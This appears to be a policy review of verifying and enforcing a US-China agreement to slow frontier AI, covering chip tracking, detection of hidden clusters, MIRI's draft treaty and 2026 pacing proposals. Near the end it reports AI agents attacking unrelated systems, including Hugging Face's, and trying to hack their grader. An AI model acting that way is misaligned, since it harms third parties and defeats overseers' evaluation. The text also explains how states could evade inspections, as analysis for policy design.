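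A network tap would record some of the data that passes through a cluster. Individual AI chips exchange terabytes every second over proprietary connections, which a manufacturer would have to redesign to allow a tap. Connections between servers are slower and easier to tap, but they still carry enough data to fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the tap could keep only samples. Inspectors would have to work out from the samples whether the cluster had run only the declared program. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

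Sensors are less intrusive, and inspectors can use them to do a kind of bookkeeping. They estimate how many hours of chip time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Inspectors use it to estimate how many hours the declared work should have taken, then compare that estimate with the hours the power meters show the chips were running. They also re-run random pieces of the declared work on trusted machines to check that it was real.

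The weak point is the estimate of utilization. Suppose inspectors assume that a company gets 40% of peak speed from a cluster of 100,000 chips, when its engineers have secretly achieved 50%. The company could finish its declared work in 80% of the time and use the remaining 20% for something else, equivalent to having a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips. Inspectors can guard against this by assuming high utilization, but then an honest company with less skillful engineers will appear to be cheating.

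#### People who might talk

The last three layers rely on large groups being hard to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Those counts exclude most of the people who build and maintain the data centers.

An employee whose office and computer are under surveillance can't safely report anything online. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies should have to send employees on regular visits to a building that the inspectors control, so that a visit would not give a whistleblower away. Inspectors could show visitors parts of the company's declaration and ask if anything was wrong. Rewards might also help; in 2023 the SEC, the American financial regulator, awarded $600 million to whistleblowers.

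A determined state would respond by using a small, loyal team and watching it closely. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreign inspectors would also take a far greater risk than an American who reports a bank. Baker and colleagues mention asylum as a possible incentive but concede that it is unclear whether any incentive would be strong enough.

Intelligence agencies can monitor the other side without its permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But they rarely show their evidence, and other countries remember that American intelligence was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Under an agreement, spying would support the inspections, whereas under MAIM it would help a government decide what to sabotage.

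#### How much the layers add up to

If three independent layers of checks each caught 40% of cheaters, together they would catch 78%. Baker and colleagues also expect the layers to strengthen each other, because breaking a chip's security takes experts who might talk. But some failures would affect several layers at once. A small, loyal team would be hard to detect through whistleblower programs, interviews or spies, so the true figure would probably be lower than 78%.

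They conclude that it will probably remain possible to evade the three technical layers until the engineering improves substantially. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford and some two dozen other institutions, gives a slightly more confident assessment. It finds that governments could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

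There has been little sign of that effort. Baker and colleagues found that the main project on tamper-proof add-on devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, which would buy fewer than 140 H100s. Another $2 million to $10 million was due in 2025 for hardware of this kind. The estimates of "one to two years" start from when serious work begins, and it seems that work on most of these tools has not reached that point.

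### How long a cheater would need

The time that a hidden cluster would need for a training run is

days = C / (N × r × 86,400)

where C is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips, r is the number of useful operations each chip does per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and around 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. The table gives the results for a run of 10²⁶ operations and for one of 5 × 10²⁶, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The last column supposes that better algorithms have cut the cost of the smaller run to a third.

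| Hidden H100s | 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations, cut to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 4 years | 96 days |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 290 days | 19 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days | 10 days |

For comparison, the IAEA aims to detect the theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month if the material is ready for use in a bomb. Monthly inspections would easily be frequent enough to interrupt a training run on 10,000 chips, but a run on 100,000 chips might finish between two visits.

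A cluster of 100,000 chips, however, is much harder to hide, because it would draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Scher and Thiergart thought that searching for secret data centers might work for those with more than 50,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, puts the threshold at the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. A cluster small enough to stay hidden would therefore probably be slow. But the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis based on public information, and the survey acknowledges that researchers have hardly studied cases where the owner is trying to hide the cluster.

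The cheater also has to acquire the chips and put them somewhere, which gives the other side much more time to detect the cheating. If an intelligence service had a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret site, it would have about a 10% chance of noticing it during a 29-day training run and about a 63% chance during a 290-day run. If the site also took two years to build, and was just as visible during construction, those chances would rise to 93% and 97%. The 10% is invented, but construction time would have a similar effect at other modest rates. When Western leaders exposed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, Iran had been working on it for at least two years but was not yet enriching uranium there.

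A government would still need time to respond after detecting a possible violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that after an ambiguous finding, inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand that a suspect cluster pause. The IAEA and Iran spent years on exchanges of this kind. A government that discovered a 29-day training run on day 20 would have nine days to complete all three steps before the run ended.

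Finishing one training run would not win the contest, though. It would give the cheater a good model, but Aschenbrenner's account of victory requires a huge workforce of automated AI researchers running on all of a leading company's chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could run only a tiny fraction of that workforce, and the researchers' experiments would need some of the same chips. This is good evidence that a state could not easily win from a secret site, as long as inspectors had accounted for most of the world's chips.

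A government might instead break the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centers for a forbidden project. North Korea expelled its nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. With AI, a country with a million H100s in declared data centers could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days. The other side would know at once, but that would not slow the run. It could restart its own program, so the country that broke the agreement would gain a lead of roughly the time its rival took to respond.

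Some hardware could make an agreement harder to violate. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new license, and the agreement could require several parties to approve each license. Such a chip would enforce the rules as well as reveal violations. It would also give foreigners a way to switch off a country's AI industry, which neither Washington nor Beijing would readily accept.

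### Better algorithms and scattered chips

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as they were in 2024, a secret project that needs 290 days today would need 96 next year and 32 the year after. It would also need fewer chips for the same result, and at some point a dangerous project might fit into a cluster too small for anyone to find. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centers, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers.

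Baker and colleagues doubt that controlling compute can prevent violations indefinitely. They think verification can let governments monitor the most advanced AI while preparing defenses for when similar capabilities become cheap to develop. Countries could keep verification effective for longer by restricting chip production and the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would restrict dangerous research as well as the size of training runs.

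Limits on research are much harder to check than limits on chips, because an idea can be written in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that work on verification could serve as a guide for evaders.

Developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads a run across several sites. This could make fast training harder to detect. A state that wanted to cheat could divide 100,000 chips among twenty buildings with 5,000 each, and none of them would stand out from the air. The run would lose some efficiency because communication between distant sites is slow, but a state that cared more about secrecy might accept that.

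Distributed training is the main reason that Scher and Thiergart want to track chips from the factory onward. A chip missing from the register is missing whether it sits in a vast data center or a small one. Production figures give some idea of how good the accounting would have to be. Out of the 600,000 chips that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026, a secret project could take 10,000 if the factory's records were wrong by less than 2%. (Huawei's chips are slower than H100s, so the project would take longer than the table suggests.)

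Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how fast chips already under inspection can exchange data. A group of, say, 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to carry text to and from users, but too slow for the updates that chips must share to train a large model together. This would require only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. It is one of the more promising ideas because checking how chips are wired is easier than checking what they are computing.

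### Research that looks like ordinary use

Limits on data exchange would prevent large training runs but would allow inference, including inference by models that do AI research. A model that designs a better training method uses chips in much the same way as one that fixes a bank's software, since both read text, write code and run it. Power meters can help distinguish training from inference, but they can't show what the inference is for.

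The most serious gap may be forbidden research done by AI systems on declared chips, since an intelligence explosion would consist largely of such work. A company with hundreds of thousands of declared chips could assign some of its AI systems to this research without building anything or moving any chips. It would eventually have to run experiments and train a new model, which inspectors might notice. But the systems' discoveries would reduce the compute needed to train that model.

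To see the difference, inspectors would have to know what the models were reading and writing, which only the chip-based tools and the best network taps could show them. Human inspectors could not read it all, and companies would not want them to. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI systems as auditors, because these can read quickly and have their memories wiped afterward. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear when AI agents would be good enough for this. Agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so ability is less of an obstacle, but both governments would still have to trust the auditor.

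Automation also weakens the layers of verification that depend on people. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer employees know about it and a secret project needs fewer accomplices. Baker and colleagues point out that people would still run the companies and maintain the data centers. They also raise the possibility of training the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could remove that training, but would then be another potential whistleblower.

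Scher and Thiergart thought that a few years of work would probably make it feasible to build AI systems like those of 2024 that refuse to violate international agreements. They thought doing the same for much more capable systems might be as hard as alignment itself. An agreement meant to buy time for alignment research could not safely depend on such refusals from those systems, because they might require alignment to be solved first.

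### Checking without giving away secrets

A company's code, data and model weights are the best evidence that it is keeping the rules, but they are also what a rival most wants to steal. The United States has more to lose from exposing them as long as its models are ahead. An inspector who learned a new training method could help China catch up more easily than a spy could, and American companies would raise that objection with Congress. China might worry more about the register of data centers, which would also be a list of targets for sabotage. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

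An article in Lawfare proposes "privacy-preserving" computation, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, along with evidence that it used the right program and data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues for cryptographic proofs that outsiders can check without seeing a model's weights. It is mildly encouraging that a Chinese scholar and an American policy site have both published arguments for this approach, since it would spare both governments from having to open their labs.

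Such a proof can show that a certain model passed a certain test, but it can't show that there is no second model. To rule that out, inspectors still have to account for the chips. The proof also depends on the security of the machine that produces it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the security features of existing chips to run a confidential safety test with Anthropic. That worked, but the partners trusted each other and neither was trying to break into the hardware.

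Rivals could check compliance by running tests on a computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines in an inner room, so they would know that the tests were genuine. The country under inspection would control the outer room, search everyone who left, and block radio signals. Its code and models could go in, but little more than a verdict of "pass" or "fail" would come out. This is more believable than asking both sides to trust a chip, because each would use its own guards to protect what it cared about. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless called such shared infrastructure "a tall order", and listed it among the things governments need to start building early.

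The verification methods also involve a trade-off between openness and security. If both sides can examine every detail of a sensor, each can make sure it is not a listening device, but can also look for ways to make it give false readings. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some of the methods and keeping others secret, so that a cheater could never be sure what it had to evade.

### What American and Chinese researchers think is possible

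On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include researchers from both countries. The paper discusses how to turn general aims into specific claims that someone can check. It groups the methods into "oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification", which correspond roughly to inspectors and records, cryptographic evidence, and hardware.

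The researchers say that the verification methods "vary in maturity", and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, more testing, and discussions with officials and industry. They see verification as a way to widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate, and to prepare for AI systems that may call for more ambitious measures. These claims are modest, but it is notable that researchers from two rival countries could agree on them. They also want research and development that both sides trust, which matters because a sensor designed only by Americans would be of little use in a Chinese data center.

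Countries developing tools together to check an AI agreement could learn from past cooperation on nuclear testing. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Their governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of such tests, but did not bring it into force until 1990, after agreeing on how to check it.

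The history between the United States and China is less encouraging. In the 1990s their nuclear laboratories worked together on methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and demonstrated them jointly in Beijing in 1998. The program ended soon afterward, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Joint AI research would be at least as vulnerable to such a scandal, since American companies already accuse Chinese companies of copying their models. But both countries accept international inspectors at their chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Beijing doesn't object to inspection in principle.

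*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon, finds that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. Panda also complains that people who work on AI confuse two kinds of inspection. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear program is not secretly supplying a weapons program, while arms control inspectors check that two rivals are keeping an agreement with each other. An AI agreement would need elements of both, because Washington would have to supervise its own companies and then convince Beijing that it had. *How to Catch a GPU* does not analyze this second step or how anyone would respond to a violation.

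Panda also warns against designing for the worst case, which Scher and Thiergart do by assuming an opponent who spends billions on deception. Panda's advice suits large nuclear arsenals, which leave room for a little cheating. It suits AI only if a single undetected project could not be decisive. But a government that demands near-certain detection will never sign an agreement, and under the compliance condition, a much lower chance of detection may be enough if the penalty is heavy or the gain from cheating is uncertain.

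The technical tools for checking compliance are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's review of the field dated 1 December. A government that wanted an agreement now would therefore have to rely on crude methods. A halt to training would probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to make sure they stayed shut, since it is fairly easy to tell whether a large data center is switched off. Better tools would let companies turn the chips back on for permitted uses, which would make an agreement much cheaper to keep.

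## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), builds a draft treaty around simple rules that even crude inspections could enforce, such as a limit on how many AI chips anyone may keep in one place.

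*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles with specific numbers. MIRI calls most of these numbers guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

### Two members with a veto each

In Article I, each member promises not to develop superintelligence, not to let anyone in its territory do so, and not to obstruct reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which system would meet that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to develop superintelligence.

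The United States and China join first and make up the Executive Council, which decides by consensus (Article III). A technical body under the Council runs the inspections and adjusts the treaty's numerical limits. Its director can change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, gave these powers to a fifteen-member council that took most decisions by majority vote.

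The two-member council reflects more realistically who has power over AI, but it weakens the inspections. Under Article X, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice "challenge inspection", which the Council must approve by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections of their own sites. In the earlier version, a majority could have overruled them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, lets its council stop one only by a three-quarters vote.

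The same veto would protect either country from a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, which the other promises not to obstruct, and refusing an inspection would itself be suspicious. Negotiators could easily rewrite the clause, but it would be harder to get two superpowers to accept inspectors they can't turn away.

### The caps on training

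Article IV sorts training runs by how many operations they use:

- Anyone may do a run below 10²² operations without asking.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer has to show them its code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Nobody may do a run above 10²⁴, except for uses that the technical body considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

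People could keep using models trained before the treaty, however large, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

The cap of 10²⁴ operations is well below what companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 500 times the cap. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and calls the cap a "gamble" that 10²⁴ operations are too few. MIRI set the cap low partly because better algorithms would let developers do more with each operation by the time governments signed.

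A year later, that allowance may be largely used up. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run at the cap can now produce a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ operations when the cap was set. But a MIRI analysis published in December 2025 suggested that the compute needed to match an existing model might be falling by a factor of 60 a year. In that case, the cap already allows the equivalent of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and governments signing now would need a lower cap to get the same protection.

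### Why the limit is sixteen chips

Article V requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect university labs but very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely. Article VI extends the tracking to factories and lets the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes.

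The limit is so low because even a small cluster can do a lot of computing if it runs for long enough. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have traditionally used for training. For 16 of them to reach the cap would take

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues estimate a shorter time, two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, and chips that achieve 50% of their peak speed instead of 40%. Two years is the safer figure for a treaty, because a cheater would use the fastest method available. At that speed, the same 16 chips would need about a thousand years for a run the size of Grok 4's.

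The table uses the authors' assumptions. Its last column gives their deadlines for finding and registering clusters, counted from the day the treaty takes effect.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
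| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each listed size would need to reach the cap, but they fit the sizes in between less well. A cluster of 900 chips could reach the cap in 13 days but would not have to be registered until day 100. This gap matters little if the gamble behind the cap succeeds, since one model at the cap would then be harmless. The timetable also conflicts with Article V, which gives members 120 days to register everything.

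A bigger objection is that governments can't find all the chips. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. MIRI admits that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If a secret project gathered 100,000 of them in one place, it could reach the cap in three hours.

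The paper argues that most of the world's chips are in a few large facilities, so governments could secure the majority within days. To find the rest, they would check sales records, interview technicians, pay people to hand chips in, and run sting operations against smugglers. This is a reasonable plan for private owners, but it would do much less to uncover chips that a government was hiding from the other side. For those, the paper relies on foreign intelligence and whistleblowers.

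### Limits on research

Capping compute would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less of it. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a training run equivalent to Grok 4's would fit under the cap in less than six years. If it fell 60-fold each year, that would take about 18 months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, almost two years' worth of progress at the slower rate.

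Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, or much cheaper ones
- training methods that spread a run across many sites or get around the limits
- better ways of making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal.

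The authors say they are "not excited" about restricting research. They expect the restrictions to do negligible harm outside AI, which seems optimistic for chips, because factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and phone processors. In the United States, the restrictions would also be challenged in court. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but later dropped the case.

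Under Article IX, enforcement would depend on monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview them, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Most researchers want a legal job and a salary, so a ban would stop most of the work even if nobody checked. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might escape notice and find a kind of AI that needs little compute.

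The paper also responds to the objection that the treaty's surveillance would help authoritarian governments. It argues that superintelligence would be worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the treaty would have created the surveillance for little benefit.

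### Taking away the means to break out

MAIM is meant to remove the motive for the secret race that Aschenbrenner expected under a treaty. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that this won't be enough, because some governments and companies want superintelligence too badly for threats to deter them, so the treaty's members would have to "make it impossible for anyone to create ASI [artificial superintelligence] with unsafe methods". A cheater would need hidden chips and researchers, and would have to make every algorithmic advance itself, since nobody else would be publishing any.

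This reference's compliance condition can show the effect. Suppose that a cheater who avoids detection has only a chance p of reaching superintelligence, and otherwise ends up as well off as if it had complied. The condition becomes

d ≥ p(W − R) / (pW + (1 − p)R + L)

With W at 100 and R and L both at 20, inspectors need to catch 67% of cheaters if a breakout is certain to succeed, 50% if its chance of success (p) is one half, and 29% if p is one fifth. Making a breakout harder can therefore make up for fairly poor inspections.

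The limits on research would also slow the rapid technological change that, in Aschenbrenner's view, makes disarmament unstable. After ten years of little progress, a crash program would have to start with ten-year-old methods.

The treaty does much less to prevent an open breakout, because members keep their chips. A country that expelled inspectors from a data center with 100,000 H100s could exceed the cap the same day. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because it would mean giving up today's AI services, and they hope that a willingness to enforce the treaty will be enough to deter a breakout. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

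Aschenbrenner's objection therefore still applies, but more narrowly. If one government left the treaty and the other reacted quickly, the first would gain only a short head start, and would spend part of it catching up on research that the treaty had prevented. The temptation to leave would be much weaker than he described, but stronger if secret research had continued or if the permitted models could do AI research themselves.

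The last possibility has become more serious since the draft was written. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. The early signs of automated research at Moonshot came less than a year later. A treaty signed now would leave much better models in legal use than the draft was designed for, and inspectors would have to check what those models were working on, which is the hardest kind of monitoring. Article VII requires owners to turn off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Strict enforcement with today's tools could close many of the services the draft was meant to preserve.

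### Countries that stay out, and the use of force

Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably reach the current frontier in a couple of years, so the treaty has to cover countries that never signed it.

Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members would normally be refused the chips and the machines for making them. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members, and sharing the cost of monitoring so that poorer countries can afford to join. Restricting access could work well because very few companies make the essential equipment, and nearly all of them are in the United States or countries friendly to it. The main exception is China's chip industry, but China would be a founding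 member.

Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. That precedent is encouraging by ordinary standards but worrying by those of Scher and colleagues, who think that even one superintelligence built in defiance of their treaty could be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

This is why Article XII allows force. If a member has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the site. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the danger is over. The other members promise not to retaliate.

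These are the threats behind MAIM with rules attached. The rules help because an undeclared cluster or a locked-out inspector is much easier to recognize than a rival's progress in automating research. But a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not have promised to refrain from retaliating. Even if China signed, its signature would be a weak guarantee that it would accept an American strike on a Chinese data center. The authors reply that states already attack programs that frighten them, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025, and that spelling out the conditions for an attack makes a mistake less likely.

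The rules for leaving are even less plausible. Under Article XV a country gives twelve months' notice, then hands over or destroys its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government would have little reason to leave unless it planned to race, in which case it would not give up this hardware. The clause is mainly useful as a warning that the remaining members will treat a country that leaves and keeps its chips as a threat.

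### The cost, and the lack of political will

The paper acknowledges that under the treaty the world would give up the benefits of more capable general-purpose AI, companies and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. American companies' advantage in compute would be worth little if nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations. These losses lower R for the United States in the compliance condition. If R were 10 instead of 20, the United States would comply only if d were at least 0.75.

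Scher and colleagues think these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction, and point out that regulators don't tolerate anything close to that risk from nuclear power. Someone who puts the chance much lower, or who thinks a halt would only postpone the danger, could reasonably disagree. A long halt would also harm people if better general-purpose AI would have cured diseases sooner.

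Neither government has sought a halt. The authors wrote that as of mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a near miss, public pressure or better-informed leaders could change things quickly. In the meantime, the two countries could promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, then set up hotlines and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

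*The Coalition* compares the treaty to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Hitler. Chinese Nationalists and Communists likewise suspended a civil war to fight Japan. These alliances show that hatred and mistrust need not prevent cooperation, but the allies faced an enemy that was already attacking them. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and each partner might hope to build and control it.

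### How the halt would end

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough. They don't estimate how many years alignment needs because they don't think anyone knows how hard it is. They would rather risk a treaty that lasts too long than one that expires too early.

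The paper proposing the treaty suggests several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong protections against misuse and theft, and a single, internationally monitored project to develop superintelligence. None of these conditions is in the treaty's articles, so in practice the halt would end when Washington and Beijing both agreed to change the rules, or when one of them withdrew.

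During the halt, alignment researchers would have time to work without a competitor about to overtake them, and could study existing models. They would not have the AI workforce Aschenbrenner was counting on. Scher and colleagues call having AI systems solve alignment an "irresponsible gamble", because the first systems capable of helping might not be controllable, and safer, weaker ones might not be able to solve the problem quickly.

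But the halt would also hinder alignment research, because some methods can only be tested on models more capable than today's, which the treaty would stop anyone from training. The technical body could make exceptions for safety work, as long as neither government vetoed them. Without such exceptions, researchers might spend twenty years developing methods on old models and still be unable to show that they work on more capable ones. The proposed international project could provide models for this research by training slightly stronger ones one at a time, with a full round of tests before each step. It would do this under two governments' supervision, while the treaty banned such development for everyone else.

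## Proposals of 2026 to slow frontier AI together

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no leading lab stopped. In October 2025 the institute released a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. By September 2026 several of those heads were asking for a slowdown themselves, though a much milder one.

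### The employees' request

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control the results. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the means to slow them all down together. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

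The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, without saying when anyone should use it. Someone who doubted that a slowdown would ever be necessary could still sign as a precaution, which may be why so many senior people did. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining of commercial pressure and now works at Anthropic.

Some signers added comments that went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that nobody was willing to quit alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it helped make it common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, each side holds back only if it expects the other to, so it helps if people at rival companies know that their counterparts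 are worried too. But all the signers worked for frontier companies, so the statement did not show what anyone in the Chinese government thought.

### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the employees' statement and then made his own proposal. He had seen little value in the 2023 pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, he wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compared studying them to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

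Two developments had persuaded Amodei that it was time to slow down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

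His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with their governments' help.
- **Global coordination.** The democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify them.

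Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Amodei stressed that pacing would not mean halting training. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law that would slow it instead. Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The government could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable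 risk.

The waiting period is meant to slow the loop that drives an intelligence explosion. It would give evaluators time to examine each model before it influenced its successor. It would also be easier to check than a general limit on progress, since inspectors inside the company could see which model the researchers were using.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, likes the idea but estimates that it would gain much less than a year or two. In his group's simulations, a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's model of how automated research would speed up. The simulations also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. A company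 that could decide which of its models were "significantly" better would be delayed less.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei had previously supported something close to Aschenbrenner's deal after victory. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by denying its rivals chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States.

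In the September essay, Amodei added negotiation to this policy without giving up the attempt to stay ahead. He still asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. But he also wanted to talk to Beijing while the outcome of the race was undecided. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarizes his list of possible agreements, ordered by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release. The hardest would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

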